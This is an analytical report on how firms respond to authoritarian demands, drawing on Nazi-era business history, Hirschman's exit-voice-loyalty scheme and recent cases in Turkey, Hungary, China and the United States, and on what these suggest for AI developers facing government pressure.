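# Corporate Accommodation to Authoritarian Governments and What It Predicts for AI Firms

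## What accommodation means and how firms respond to authoritarian demands

Corporate accommodation is any adjustment a firm makes to satisfy an authoritarian government, from keeping quiet to giving active help. A government is authoritarian when its courts, legislature, press and elections cannot effectively check it. Historians have studied accommodation mostly in Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa, while political scientists have worked more on China, Russia, Turkey and Hungary. Both groups ask what companies usually do when such a government asks something of them, and why.

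Firms usually go along with authoritarian demands, and do so quietly. In EuropeNow's *Business and Populism in Europe (and Beyond)* (2022), Magnus Feldmann and Glenn Morgan summarize the findings of their edited book of country studies on business and right-wing populism. Most firms keep a low profile, and very few oppose a government in public. Some of the cases come from working democracies, where speaking up is fairly safe, so one would expect at least as much quiet under harsher rule. The reasons firms behave this way are much more contested, and the debate is hard to follow without first distinguishing the ways a firm can respond.

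- Cooperation means doing what the government asks. In tsarist Russia, according to Kozminski University's *When Business Serves the Tsar*, the privately owned shipping company Kavkaz i Merkurii sailed under the imperial coat of arms and served as a de facto arm of the navy.
- Hedging means cooperating in part while keeping other options open, for example by moving ownership abroad or running a separate local product. Many Western companies "suspended" their Russian operations in 2022 without giving them up, a step that Journal of Management Studies' *Corporate Exit Strategies in Repressive Regimes* classes as a change in the degree of control.
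- Preemptive compliance means doing what a government is expected to want before it gives an order or carries out a threat. Azpúrua (2025), in *For Companies in China, Political Loyalty Comes at a Cost*, describes research by Jaya Wen of Harvard Business School, who found that from 2015 Chinese corporate reports increasingly echoed Communist Party rhetoric as firms tried to lower their risk of expropriation.
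- Refusal means openly declining a demand, whether in negotiation, in public or in court. The American media group that owned the Polish television channel TVN publicly fought a law that would have ended the channel in its existing form, until Poland's president vetoed it.
- Exit means ending operations in a country or a line of business, by closing or by selling to someone else. Many foreign banks in Hungary sold to local owners after Viktor Orbán's government used legislation to stop them from operating profitably.

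The banks' exit from Hungary shows that leaving a country is not necessarily resistance, because the government wanted them gone and the buyers were more directly under its control than the banks had been.

A firm can also combine several of these responses. TVN's owner fought the law and kept broadcasting, and it raised the prospect of leaving Poland partly to bring Washington into the argument. Under apartheid, some foreign companies transferred their South African businesses to ostensibly independent trusts while trying to keep effective control and a way back in. Customers at home saw this as an exit, but it was closer to a hedge. Asking whether a company resisted or collaborated therefore rarely helps, because the answer tends to differ from one demand to the next.

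### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most writing on the subject borrows its vocabulary from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is about what people do when an organization they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improving things, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving. Looking back on the book, Hirschman wrote that he had assumed people generally lose nothing by leaving unless they feel loyalty, while trying to influence an organization takes time, effort and perhaps money. So fewer people complain where leaving is easy.

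Feldmann and Morgan applied the exit, voice and loyalty scheme to relations between firms and governments, and found that each term covers more than one response. Exit can be partial, merely threatened or coerced. Voice can be loud, meaning open public opposition, or soft, meaning influence behind the scenes. Loyalty can be explicit endorsement or just the absence of opposition. Businesses much prefer soft voice, but populist governments rely on public conflict and tend to close the usual private channels.

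By one account, whether and how loudly a firm speaks up depends on how seriously the government threatens it, how much it benefits from the government's other policies, and how firmly the government is in power. Opposition is least risky before a government has entrenched itself, but that is also when firms see the least reason for it and some are looking forward to lower taxes and lighter regulation. By the time the damage is clear, the government can withdraw licenses and use friendly courts against firms that oppose it.

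Hirschman's terms do not match the five responses exactly. Refusal is a strong form of voice, but cooperation and preemptive compliance both count as loyalty. The difference between those two matters for prediction because a government that gets what it wants before asking never has to show whether it would have punished a refusal. Hirschman also devised the terms for customers and members. Unlike a shop that loses a customer, a government can seize the factory of a firm that leaves, and it can punish a firm that complains.

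### Home and host governments

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) examines how the ability to move wealth abroad can restrain governments, an idea it traces back two centuries. Montesquieu thought the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that merchants could send abroad, had forced princes to govern more wisely because wealth could now leave without a trace. Adam Smith observed that land ties its owner to one country, while the owner of movable capital can take it elsewhere when tax authorities become too intrusive. The modern equivalent is a multinational corporation that moves a subsidiary out of a country it considers unsafe.

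A firm's threat to leave works much better against a host government (the government of a country where the firm operates but is not based) than against its home government. Hirschman pointed out that owners of capital in the largest and most powerful countries feel they have nowhere else to go, and he expected them to turn to voice instead, meaning elaborate efforts to shape public opinion and policy. He also did not think capital flight was always a defense against arbitrary rule, since in his day the wealthy often used it to block taxes or social reforms. A company's threat to leave is therefore weak evidence that the demand it faces is abusive.

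A host government can seize a company's subsidiary, but a home government has authority over its headquarters, its executives and most of its staff. The home government also issues export licenses and is often an important customer. To leave, the company would have to start again in another country, perhaps without permission to take its technology.

If Hirschman was right, firms should be most vocal at home. Feldmann and Morgan give reason to doubt this. They find that entrenched governments have many ways to retaliate, and that firms default to silent loyalty where voice is too risky and exit is not viable. The two views are compatible if firms' responses depend on the strength of a country's institutions, with companies lobbying and suing freely while courts and elections still work and falling silent as those fail. This is an inference from the two accounts and needs testing case by case.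 How firms respond to their home governments bears directly on AI, because the companies that train the most capable models are overwhelmingly American or Chinese, and the government with the most power over each of them is its own.

Even a host country is harder for some firms to leave than for others. Banks can leave more easily than carmakers, which have more money sunk in plants, and a small company that depends on a local market usually cannot leave at all.

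### What governments ask for

*The rise of authoritarian capitalism* (Bull, 2025) describes an economic system that favors private property and profit but makes access to finance, contracts and investment opportunities depend on political loyalty. A government in such a system can usually persuade firms to comply with its requests without confiscating anything.

Governments' requests have been fairly constant. They want goods and services, above all for their armed forces, as the Russian navy did from Kavkaz i Merkurii. They also want money. In late 2024 Mali's junta arrested several senior figures from a Canadian mining company, reportedly to make the firm pay more tax, according to Freedom House's *When Business Meets Autocracy, the Stakes Rise for Everyone*. Sometimes the money goes to a party instead of the treasury. Erb Institute's *Recognizing and Countering Authoritarian Threats to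 Democracy* describes a meeting in February 1933 at which more than twenty German industrialists made large donations to the Nazi election campaign.

They also want information. Nicaragua's government monitors private financial and business activity and has tracked dissidents' transactions even outside the country, and banks are an obvious source of such records. Another standing demand is silence. Staff at international firms in China, for example, come under pressure not to discuss the country's policies or human rights abuses, according to Freedom House. Finally, governments want legitimacy, the appearance that respectable people support them. The head of the Turkish construction company Özak Global regularly hosted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan at the firm's resort and openly backed the 2017 referendum that replaced Turkey's parliamentary system with a strong presidency. In return, according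 to *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?* (Sinanoglu, Way and Levitsky, 2025), a ministry bypassed regulations and court injunctions to secure him a billion-dollar property deal in Istanbul.

From AI developers, governments want versions of the same things:

- Control of what models say. China has since 2023 required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which combines the old demands for silence and legitimacy in a single product rule.
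- User data. People tell chatbots about their health, their politics and their plans, in their own words, and a log of those conversations is a richer source than most bank records.
- Military and police use without the firm's own restrictions, the issue in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense.
- Exclusive access. This can mean first use of a new model, or a bar on selling it to a rival state.

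Democracies make some of these demands too. Police with a warrant ask for user data every day, and most people think they should be able to. The cases differ in whether the company can refuse and argue its case before an independent judge.

### Why the American cases belong here

That test is also why this report includes the United States. Selective punishment is the use of state power against a particular firm because of what it said, whom it served or what it refused. Since 2025, American officials have threatened and penalized companies by name. President Trump signed executive orders against specific law firms. In September 2025, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, threatened Disney over remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, a comedian on its ABC network. ABC took Kimmel off the air and soon brought him back.

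Michigan Public's *Concerns over autocracy in the U.S. continue to grow* (2026) covers the episode and includes a partial defense from the law professor Jonathan Turley. He thinks the administration has legitimate complaints about liberal bias in news organizations and universities, but says this does not justify some of its methods.

Outside the United States, governments usually hide the political motive for this kind of pressure. In July 2013, shortly after Erdoğan accused a hotel owned by Koç Holding, Turkey's largest conglomerate, of harboring protesters, Treasury agents raided several of the group's companies. Koç's shares lost value for months while officials denied any political motive, and the group settled after eighteen months. Sinanoglu and colleagues explain that tax audits are useful for this purpose because their criteria are technical and opaque, so nobody can easily prove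 that a target was chosen for political reasons. An executive order that names a law firm leaves much less room for doubt, so the American cases are unusually good evidence of how firms respond to political pressure, whether or not one calls the government authoritarian.

Scholars disagree about what to call the US political system in Trump's second term. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* (2026) that it has become competitive authoritarianism, in which elections are still real but incumbents systematically abuse state institutions to tilt them. They consider it comparable to Orbán's Hungary and think it is unlikely to last.

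American Affairs' *Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?* (June 2025) argues that the United States clearly meets the definition of democracy because it has free elections, independent courts and a well-funded opposition. In the interview *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), the political scientist Frances Lee concluded that the normal electoral check had worked after the president's party lost the November 2026 midterms and he accepted the result.

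Political scientists were already divided before the midterms. In a July 2026 survey of 568 of them for Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 55% chose the description of a country with free and fair elections but only moderate checks on power, and 41% chose unfair elections and weak checks. The midterms have not settled the disagreement. In *The new consensus about Trump and democracy is wrong*, Beauchamp (2026) argues that Trump did try to seize authoritarian power and failed at the most crucial parts, but that it would be a mistake to think the danger is over.

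### How cases come to be studied

Scholars mostly study notorious cases, such as the companies that used forced labor under the Nazis, or Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the Russian oil magnate who funded opposition parties and then spent ten years in prison. They rarely study cases like a regional supplier that dropped an outspoken director and never heard from the ministry again. Yet Feldmann and Morgan found that this kind of silent loyalty is very common and often uneventful. The record is therefore much better evidence of how accommodation works than of how often it happens. It probably also makes refusal look more dangerous than it is, because firms that governments ruin for refusing get more news coverage than firms that refuse and are left alone.

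Company files are also hard to study because private firms can generally decide whether and when outsiders read them. Many large German companies admitted independent historians to their wartime records only in the 1980s and 1990s, under pressure from critics and lawyers, when most of the managers concerned were already dead. Firms that open their files may be those with more favorable records or those that scandal left with little choice, so they are not a representative sample. Preemptive compliance leaves the fewest records because there is no government order to file. Wen avoids the need for internal files by using published corporate reports, but these show only what companies chose to disclose. For AI developers, the evidence so far consists mainly of public statements, court filings, contracts and leaks.

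Scholars explain this uneven record in three main ways. Some think firms cooperate because they profit from it, through contracts, subsidies, weaker unions or the removal of competitors. If so, firms should volunteer even where refusal is safe. Others think firms cooperate because refusing would hurt them more, whether or not they gain anything. If so, they should stop cooperating once the threat lifts. A third group holds that firms can protect their ability to refuse if they take the right steps before the demand arrives. If so, firms under the same threat should behave differently depending on how they prepared.

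## The view that firms cooperate because it pays

People who hold the profit view think a firm builds a factory for a dictator for the same reason it builds any other factory, and that its managers weigh a government's offer much as they would a large customer's. They accept that authoritarian governments threaten firms, but think the threats explain rather little, because most firms would have agreed without them.

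Nazi Germany is a hard test of the view that firms cooperate because it pays, since the state rationed raw materials, licensed investment and jailed its opponents. If German firms still had a real choice and based it on expected profit, firms under milder governments probably have one and base it on expected profit too.

### Contracts in the Nazi economy

Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner (2006) make the most developed case for this view in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*. They argue that industrial firms under the Nazis kept ample scope to choose what to produce and where to invest. Many other economic historians had treated private ownership under the regime as a legal formality, with the state making the decisions that mattered.

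Their argument starts from the fact that the Nazi regime generally left industry in private hands. *Against the Mainstream* describes how the German state took over large commercial banks and a large industrial concern in the early 1930s, and how the Nazi regime returned public holdings to private ownership in the middle of the decade. No other Western capitalist country was systematically privatizing at the time. The regime sold companies to win political support and raise money for rearmament.

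According to Buchheim and Scherner, firms usually had freedom of contract, even in war-related projects. The state offered them several kinds of contract and let them choose, although it had the power to give orders. One reason was that officials believed private owners run things more efficiently.

Managers expected the arms boom to end eventually and worried about being left with plants that had no customers. A factory making gasoline from coal, for example, would lose its customers as soon as Germany could import cheap oil again. So managers judged each project by what it would earn over its whole life, and tried to avoid excess capacity and protect their main markets. The state offered its contracts largely in response to this worry, and they differed mainly in who would lose money if demand disappeared.

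Under a profitability guarantee, the company built and owned the plant, and the state took on nearly all the risk by guaranteeing sales at a price that covered costs, depreciation and a fixed return. In exchange, the company gave up any profit above that return. IG Farben, then the world's largest chemical group, signed such an agreement in December 1933 to expand its production of synthetic gasoline.

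With a lease, the state paid for the plant and owned it, and a private company ran it with almost none of its own capital at stake. The army used leases for factories that made explosives, which would have very few buyers in peacetime. A subsidy contract left much more of the risk with the firm. The state paid part of the construction cost, and the firm owned the plant and had to find buyers for its output afterwards. Subsidy contracts made sense for goods the firm thought it could sell anyway.

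A firm's choice of contract is therefore some evidence of its expectations. A manager who accepted a subsidy and carried the remaining risk probably believed in the product, and one who insisted on a lease probably did not.

Firms also refused state requests. In the spring of 1939 the Economics Ministry asked IG Farben to make more rayon for tires, and the company said no. It was also unwilling to put substantial money into a third synthetic rubber plant, which the regime considered urgent. Buchheim and Scherner cite both refusals as evidence that firms could turn the state down without being punished. They also describe a smaller company, the machine builder Froriep, which wanted cheap credit and a tax concession before it would expand. When officials denied the tax concession, Froriep refused to invest, and the state eventually gave in.

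These cases are good evidence that a firm could sometimes refuse, but weaker evidence about refusal in general, because all of them were disputes over money. IG Farben did not object to rearmament, and it accepted much other work for the regime. Officials could treat its refusal as a negotiating position, which they could not have done with a political refusal. IG Farben was also exceptionally hard to replace.

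Buchheim, in *German Industry in the Nazi Period*, a volume he edited, draws a similar conclusion from studies of several firms and industries. The regime never set up a centrally planned economy, but steered companies by changing the conditions they did business under. The main objection is that this account leaves out the threats behind the offers. For this reason, Hayes (2009), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, calls its central propositions half-truths.

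If Buchheim and Scherner are right, the companies look worse, because a manager who knew he could have declined can much less plausibly claim that he had no choice.

### The meeting of 20 February 1933

The contracts date from after the regime was secure. Evidence for the profit view also comes from the weeks when Hitler was still consolidating power, and much of it concerns one evening in Berlin.

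On 20 February 1933, three weeks after Hitler became chancellor and two weeks before a national election, he met between twenty and twenty-five industrialists at the official residence of Hermann Göring, the president of the German parliament. Georg von Schnitzler, a member of IG Farben's managing board, attended. In a 1945 affidavit, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Georg von Schnitzler on Hitler's Appeal to Leading German Industrialists*, he recalled that the invitation did not say what the meeting was for.

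Hitler spoke at length, mostly about the danger of communism. He also told his audience that private enterprise "cannot be maintained in the age of democracy" (quoted in Bush 2014, *February 20*). Göring then asked for money. According to the report of his remarks in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*, he said industry would find the sacrifice easier if it realized that the coming election would surely be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred.

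Gustav Krupp, the steel and arms manufacturer who headed the national industry association, thanked Hitler on behalf of the group. In his memorandum, he recorded the points he thought everyone present would agree on, including that business could flourish only in a politically strong and independent state.

After Hitler left, the banker Hjalmar Schacht proposed an election fund of 3 million Reichsmarks. As Schnitzler remembered it, the Nazis and their nationalist coalition partner were to share the fund according to their relative strength. Another guest suggested including his own center-right party, the German People's Party, and the others seem to have agreed. Nobody discussed how much each company would pay. According to Wikipedia's *Secret Meeting of 20 February 1933*, recorded contributions totaled 2,071,000 Reichsmarks, a little over two-thirds of what Schacht had asked for.

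IG Farben appears to have given the most, 400,000 Reichsmarks. Schnitzler said in 1945 that he knew of no evidence that the company had paid anything, but he was facing prosecution and had good reason to play the matter down.

The meeting fits the profit view quite well. Hitler and Göring offered to end the Communist threat and competitive elections, Krupp expressed gratitude, and the guests then gave money. But the meeting fits other explanations too. Göring, who asked for the money, also controlled the police in Prussia, the largest German state, so a guest might reasonably have wondered what would happen if he gave nothing. The fund also paid several parties, which looks partly like insurance.

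Giving also became less voluntary over time. According to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*, IG Farben paid Hitler and the party 40 million Reichsmarks between 1933 and 1944, including compulsory contributions at rates fixed for all of industry. The later payments are therefore weaker evidence of what IG Farben wanted than the first one.

### What investors thought Nazi connections were worth

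Historians long argued from letters, memoirs and trial records about how much firms stood to gain. After the Nuremberg trials, many assumed that big business had financed Hitler's rise. From the late 1960s, Henry Turner disputed this, arguing that large corporate donations before 1933 were rare, that the party largely financed itself, and that the firms that did give often spread their money across several right-wing parties as a hedge.

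In *Betting on Hitler*, Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth (2008) used monthly share prices for 751 firms on the Berlin stock exchange, from April 1932 to May 1933, to test whether firms with Nazi links did better than the rest after Hitler took office.

They first listed businessmen with links to the party. A person qualified by giving money to the party, Hitler or Göring, or by giving political support at a crucial moment. They counted the donors of 20 February, signers of the petition that urged President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor, and anyone who joined or financed one of the circles that advised the party on economic policy. They then looked up every name in a 1932 handbook of German companies and coded a firm as connected if one of these people sat on its managing board or its supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers.

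By this measure, 115 of the 751 firms, or about one in seven, had links. They were mostly large, with an average market value of 42 million Reichsmarks against 8 million for the others, and made up more than half of the total market value that the two could measure.

The comparison runs from 10 January 1933, when few people expected Hitler to become chancellor, to 10 March, just after the election. Connected shares rose by about 7% in those two months, and unconnected shares by about 0.2%. The gap is between 5 and 8 percentage points, depending on how the calculation adjusts for differences between the firms, such as size and dividends. The German market as a whole gained 12% between mid-January and June, against 11% in Britain. So investors in general showed no unusual enthusiasm for Hitler, but they did pay more for companies with connections to his party.

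The timing makes it more likely that politics caused the gap. Connected firms gained about 5% relative to other firms in the summer of 1932, around the Nazis' best election result to that date, and lost roughly half of that the following month, after Hitler's talks about entering government collapsed. Between November 1932 and January 1933, when the party seemed to be in decline, connected firms did no better than others.

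The prospect of arms contracts doesn't seem to explain why investors favored firms with Nazi links. Ferguson and Voth checked this with a list of firms useful for weapons production that the German army drew up in 1927 and 1928. Firms on the list may have gained something extra, but accounting for it hardly changed the value of Nazi links. Connected firms also did better than unconnected ones in nine of eleven industries. When Ferguson and Voth dropped the most disputed names and the firms whose only link was the February meeting, the gap shrank to 5.7 points but was still statistically significant.

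The returns look far larger than the donations. IG Farben's market value rose by 12% to 1,190 million Reichsmarks in March, and an estimated 86 million of the increase came from its Nazi connection, more than 200 times what it had donated in February.

### What share prices can show about motive

A share price reflects what investors expect, so it cannot show what a manager intended or whether the expected favors ever arrived. Ferguson and Voth leave open how many of the connections eventually paid off, and through which channels.

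They also coded a company as connected if one of its directors signed the Hindenburg petition. German directors often sat on many boards, so one signature could make several companies count as connected, including some that may never have made a decision about the Nazis. This coding is fine for estimating what a connection was worth, but it does little to explain why a particular firm had one.

There is some evidence that business interests influenced which firms formed links. Large firms, firms useful to the army and firms in regions with a strong Communist vote were more likely to have them. But these and similar characteristics explain only about a quarter of the variation, and Ferguson and Voth attribute the rest to factors such as personal acquaintance, family history and ideology.

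The size of the returns is also awkward for the profit view. If a few hundred thousand Reichsmarks could buy tens of millions in market value, it is unclear why so few firms gave. Perhaps Hitler's success surprised most of them, which would be consistent with pure profit-seeking by people who guessed wrong. Perhaps some disliked the party too much to give, which would not be consistent with pure profit-seeking. Or perhaps the Nazis approached only businessmen they thought sympathetic.

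The gap between connected and unconnected shares also can't separate reward from protection, because connected shares would pull ahead whether investors expected the regime to favor its friends or to mistreat everyone else. Unconnected shares stayed roughly flat, which suggests that favors mattered more in those first weeks, although a recovering economy could have hidden some expected harm. Investors took longer to price in the danger to Jewish-owned firms. Those firms did significantly worse than the market only when April and May are included, after the boycott of Jewish shops had begun.

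The study is therefore strong evidence that political connections were valuable, which is a premise of the profit view, but weaker evidence that firms formed them for profit.

### What this predicts for AI developers

If the profit view is right, AI developers will treat governments as customers. Without being threatened, they will compete for military and intelligence contracts and for favors that money cannot easily buy, such as permits for data centers, access to electricity or protection from foreign rivals. An authoritarian government would get much the same response as a democratic one offering the same terms.

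The Nazi contracts suggest, more specifically, that a developer would accept the risk of adapting a general-purpose model for a government at its own expense, since it can sell the model elsewhere. If officials want something that nobody else would buy, such as a model trained for a secret surveillance system, the developer would probably ask them to pay in advance or to own the equipment.

On this view, firms refuse when refusing costs little or helps the business. A developer with large commercial revenue can afford to turn down a small contract. It has reason to refuse work that would drive away customers, staff or foreign buyers, as handing over users' conversations easily could. Leaving a country can also be profitable, as it may have been for some of the companies that left Russia after 2022. Firms would often explain such refusals by price, capacity or technical readiness, though a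 developer that sells itself as trustworthy might prefer to cite principle. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether the motive was commercial or principled.

The stock market study also gives developers little reason to back a leader early. Firms whose only known link to Hitler was the February meeting, held after he took office, seem to have gained about as much as firms that had backed him before. A profit-seeking developer could reasonably wait to see who wins and then support the winner.

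A developer that gave up a large contract with no commercial benefit in sight, and kept refusing as its losses grew, would be evidence against this view. So would a developer that turned down an offer on its merits and then accepted the same or worse terms after a threat.

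## The view that firms cooperate because refusal costs more

Executives in Nazi Germany sometimes rejected a proposal on its merits and accepted it later, after a competitor had agreed or an official had explained what would happen if they refused. Peter Hayes, a historian at Northwestern University, thinks this kind of pressure shaped many decisions that the profit view treats as freely made. His 2025 book *Profits and Persecution*, which covers about 120 large German firms, sums up five decades of work on the subject.

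Hayes accepts that firms wanted money. In his account, officials rewarded cooperation with contracts and guaranteed profits and penalized refusal, so a manager usually faced both pressures at once. Officials began with a few spectacular seizures, then made constant threats, then steadily tightened their control of materials and permits. Hayes thinks managers worried most about losing their market to a more obliging rival.

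### Examples and threats

The regime attacked the property of only a few large firms, but it picked prominent ones. In 1933 it forced the sale of the aircraft maker Junkers. The next year Hjalmar Schacht, who had proposed the election fund at the February 1933 meeting, used his government powers to make reluctant companies pay for Brabag, a new firm that produced gasoline from brown coal. In 1937 the state in effect confiscated the steel companies' Salzgitter iron ore fields and gave them to a new state concern, the Hermann-Göring-Werke. The steelmakers objected until Göring threatened to use the laws against economic sabotage on anyone who resisted.

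The regime also targeted individual businessmen. Hayes's (2023) lecture *Profits and Persecution* describes how Nazi officials in the spring of 1933 confiscated the shares that Paul Reusch, head of a mining and machinery group, held in a Munich newspaper. They arrested his lawyers and held them until he accepted the loss. Reusch had opposed Gustav Krupp's policy of cooperating with the regime in the hope of influencing it, but afterwards he supported that policy. The cigarette manufacturer Philipp Reemtsma ended a corruption investigation by paying Göring a bribe of three million marks. The battery maker Günther Quandt went to jail and had to post bail of more than a million dollars.

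The regime needed less force over time. Schacht needed a decree to fund Brabag, but Göring needed only a threat to take the ore fields. In 1941 the state set up Kontinentale Öl to exploit the oil of conquered Eastern Europe, and the companies it approached simply paid their share, although the state kept control of the new firm. Hayes thinks executives had learned by then not to refuse. But the companies also wanted a part of the oil business, so this case fits the profit view about as well as it fits his.

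Officials meanwhile continued to threaten firms with state control. In September 1937 Hitler said publicly that if private enterprise failed to carry out the Four Year Plan, his program for rearmament and self-sufficiency, "the state will assume full control of business". A senior official gave bankers and insurers a similar warning in October 1938, and the vice-president of the national bank repeated it to the banks in January 1941.

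Buchheim thinks managers never took such threats seriously, because the regime would have lost more than it gained by nationalizing industry. Scherner adds that the regime seldom carried them out after 1936–37. Hayes's best reply is a memorandum from 20 October 1938. Several coal and steel executives had met in the office of Ernst Poensgen, chairman of Germany's largest steel company, to hear about a conversation with Göring. Göring wanted industry to earn another billion Reichsmarks from exports within a year, or he would appoint a commissioner with power to seize whole sectors. The memorandum's author, probably Poensgen, wrote that if the state had cause for complaint, "an expropriation will not be avoidable". This is strong evidence because he wrote it at the time, for colleagues, whereas after 1945 executives had good reason to exaggerate how frightened they had been.

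Göring partly followed through. In 1939 the regime appointed a Reich Commissar for Coal, Paul Walter, who could dictate how much coal the mines produced and who received it. Walter was so incompetent that mine owners had a new reason to cooperate: to avoid another commissioner like him.

### Degussa's three projects

Most pressure on firms was more routine and came from the officials who allocated steel, labor and building permits. By 1938, the trade controls of 1933–34 had grown into a system for rationing every factor of production. Companies had plenty of money, partly because the state capped dividends, but they could not use it to build a factory without official approval.

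In 1939, Degussa, a Frankfurt company that refined precious metals and made chemicals, had three priorities for expansion. It wanted a new plant for metallic sodium, which went into products from bleach to synthetic rubber. It also wanted a hydrogen peroxide plant and a large Central Works, which would bring many of its scattered, outdated factories onto one modern site.

Early that year Degussa asked for permits and materials for the sodium and peroxide plants. Johannes Eckell, the official responsible for the chemical industry and a former employee of Degussa's competitor IG Farben, refused both. He gave way only in March and September 1942, too late for Degussa to finish either plant before the war ended. By its own reckoning, Degussa lost first place in sodium to IG Farben and in peroxide to state-founded plants and the firms of the well-connected industrialist Albert Pietzsch, all of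 which Eckell had favored.

The regime let Degussa spend its own savings on the Central Works but withheld other support, on the grounds that the project was not vital to the war. Almost nothing happened until 1942, when the company added more formaldehyde production for the armed forces to its plans. The formaldehyde unit opened in late 1943, but nothing else was ready when the Russian army arrived in March 1945.

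War shortages made these delays worse, but Eckell first said no in peacetime. Degussa's case shows that officials could decide in which products a willing firm expanded, and that firms with better connections got the materials. It is not evidence of how the regime punished refusal, because Degussa had not defied anyone.

State money also weakened chairmen inside their own companies. In 1938–39 both IG Farben and Degussa were running short of cash because they had spent heavily on plants for rearmament and self-sufficiency. Hermann Schmitz at IG Farben and Ernst Busemann at Degussa each announced cuts, but neither could enforce them. Several of their division heads cared more about expanding with government help than about the finances of the whole company, and they had allies in the ministries and the armed forces. Busemann's successors had the same trouble with Auergesellschaft, a wholly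 owned Degussa subsidiary. Its managers produced for the Defense Ministry and kept spending and borrowing until 1945, regardless of what headquarters wanted.

Hayes concluded that such companies had become partly public through what he called indirect socialization, a description Buchheim rejects. Hayes concedes that historians have documented the pattern in only a few firms. Where the pattern occurred, the chairman and the division heads wanted different things, so it makes little sense to ask what the company wanted.

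### The state-backed rival

IG Farben's experience with synthetic fiber shows why managers worried so much about competitors. In the 1930s the regime wanted output to grow faster than the company thought sensible. When IG Farben held back, officials responded by promoting five regional fiber companies, partly with public money, rather than by seizing its plants. These companies were meant to meet the targets and compete with IG Farben.

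In October 1940, IG Farben's managers were considering whether to join the regime's plans for aluminum in Norway. A letter to the chairman warned that the Hermann-Göring-Werke might step in if the company declined. The writer recalled that the largest aluminum plant had gone to the state after the First World War, leaving the company with a fifth of German production. He expected a new state firm to reduce that share further and then move into magnesium as well.

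Hayes applies the same reasoning to synthetic rubber, made by IG Farben, and to carbon black, a powder used to strengthen rubber, made by Degussa. He accepts that both companies expected these products to be profitable in the long run, but he finds no reason to think they would have built as fast as the state demanded, or agreed to put plants at Gleiwitz and Auschwitz, unless their managers had concluded that refusing would endanger monopolies they had built through research and state help. On this reading, IG Farben made rubber for profit, but fear of losing its monopoly explains how fast and where it built. That seems to me the most useful way to combine the two explanations.

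Banks had a related worry in 1937–38, when the regime was driving Jewish owners out of business. They thought the state might set up its own company to handle the sales of these businesses. If the company succeeded, it would strengthen the case for state enterprise, and if it failed, it might ruin firms that were often the banks' former customers. So the banks financed the sales more actively.

A small case isolates the effect of a rival better than any of these. *Profits and Persecution* (Hayes 1998), an early lecture that shares its title with the book, describes how Nazi party delegates at the Hutschenreuther porcelain company in Bavaria demanded the removal of Jewish members from its supervisory board in October 1933. The chairman, Franz Urbig of Deutsche Bank, tried to persuade some of them to leave but met resistance. He let the matter drop while the main competitor, Rosenthal, also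 had a mixed board and the party had no real alternative supplier. By November 1934 Rosenthal had completed its purge, which gave the party an alternative. Urbig came under renewed pressure from the local party boss and removed all but one of the Jewish members that month.

### General Motors and Opel

General Motors owned Opel, the largest foreign-owned case. In mid-1936 Opel's managers told GM they faced "a veiled threat of confiscation". In the fall of 1939 the Americans gave up their seats on Opel's board and agreed to let the company make components for German bombers. According to Henry Turner's study, which Hayes cites, they did so only to prevent a government-authorized takeover by Junkers, the firm whose sale the regime had forced six years earlier.

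Opel faced the threat of both seizure and replacement, since the regime would have handed its factory to a competitor. Opel's owner, General Motors, worried mainly about losing the plant, which Hitler could seize even though the company's headquarters were out of his reach. This suggests that foreign owners had more reason to fear a takeover than German ones did.

The concession protected its control for about two years. After Germany declared war on the United States in December 1941, the regime put Opel under a German trustee, and Opel used forced labor. Ford's plant in Cologne had a similar history. Hayes says General Motors and Ford reclaimed the profits from that labor after the war.

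### Hayes against Buchheim and Scherner

The two sides agree on more than the sharp tone of Hayes's 2008 lecture suggests. Both accept that the economy was not centrally planned, that officials preferred paying firms to giving them orders, and that managers went on thinking about profit. They disagree about how much freedom this left:

- On regulation, Buchheim and Scherner stress the scope that firms kept despite rationing and licensing. Hayes replies that rationing covered everything by 1938 and was almost airtight from 1942.
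- On refusal, Hayes answers their unpunished cases with firms that did suffer, and with others that gave in because they had noticed.
- On investment, Hayes agrees that many managers tried to go by long-term commercial prospects, but thinks that between 1937 and 1942 a good number came to judge those prospects as the party did.
- On exports, they say a firm could keep making its old products by selling them abroad, since the regime needed foreign currency. Hayes answers that the overvalued Reichsmark usually made exports less profitable than sales at home.

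Much of the disagreement arises because the studies examine different decisions. Buchheim and Scherner studied projects the state wanted, and found bargaining and some refusals. Hayes also studied projects that firms wanted and the state blocked, and found very little bargaining over those. A company might be free to refuse to build a rubber plant but still unable to build the sodium plant it preferred.

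Neither body of evidence covers German industry as a whole. Hayes's most detailed cases are IG Farben and Degussa, two large chemical companies whose products mattered for war. He allows that Buchheim and Scherner's account may fit smaller firms, of which Froriep was one.

Other historians have not settled the matter. Hayes's lecture appeared in the German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 45 (Fall 2009)* with Buchheim and Scherner's response and his rejoinder. In *The Room for Maneuver for Firms in the Third Reich*, Banken reports a broad consensus that the state steered firms more by changing the conditions they worked under than by direct coercion. In *Big Steel and World War II*, Schanetzky still calls the extent of corporate freedom controversial. Kim Christian Priemel, reviewing Hayes's book in 2026, finds Buchheim and Scherner's results quite compatible with Hayes's and is surprised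 that the book leaves them out.

Priemel's judgment seems right. Firms could negotiate price, risk and ownership, and sometimes refuse. They had much less influence over the direction of the economy, and the largest ones knew that the state could promote a competitor if they held back. IG Farben went unpunished when it refused to make more rayon, but it had gained five new competitors after delaying on synthetic fiber. Officials may have wanted those competitors only to get more fiber, but they still weakened the company's position.

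Neither fear nor profit alone explains why firms cooperated. For large firms, Hayes's mixture of the two fits the evidence better than Buchheim and Scherner's account of a nearly normal market. This doesn't excuse the managers, because the usual penalty for holding back was a smaller market share, and most businessmen in most countries would consider protecting market share a poor reason for helping a dictatorship.

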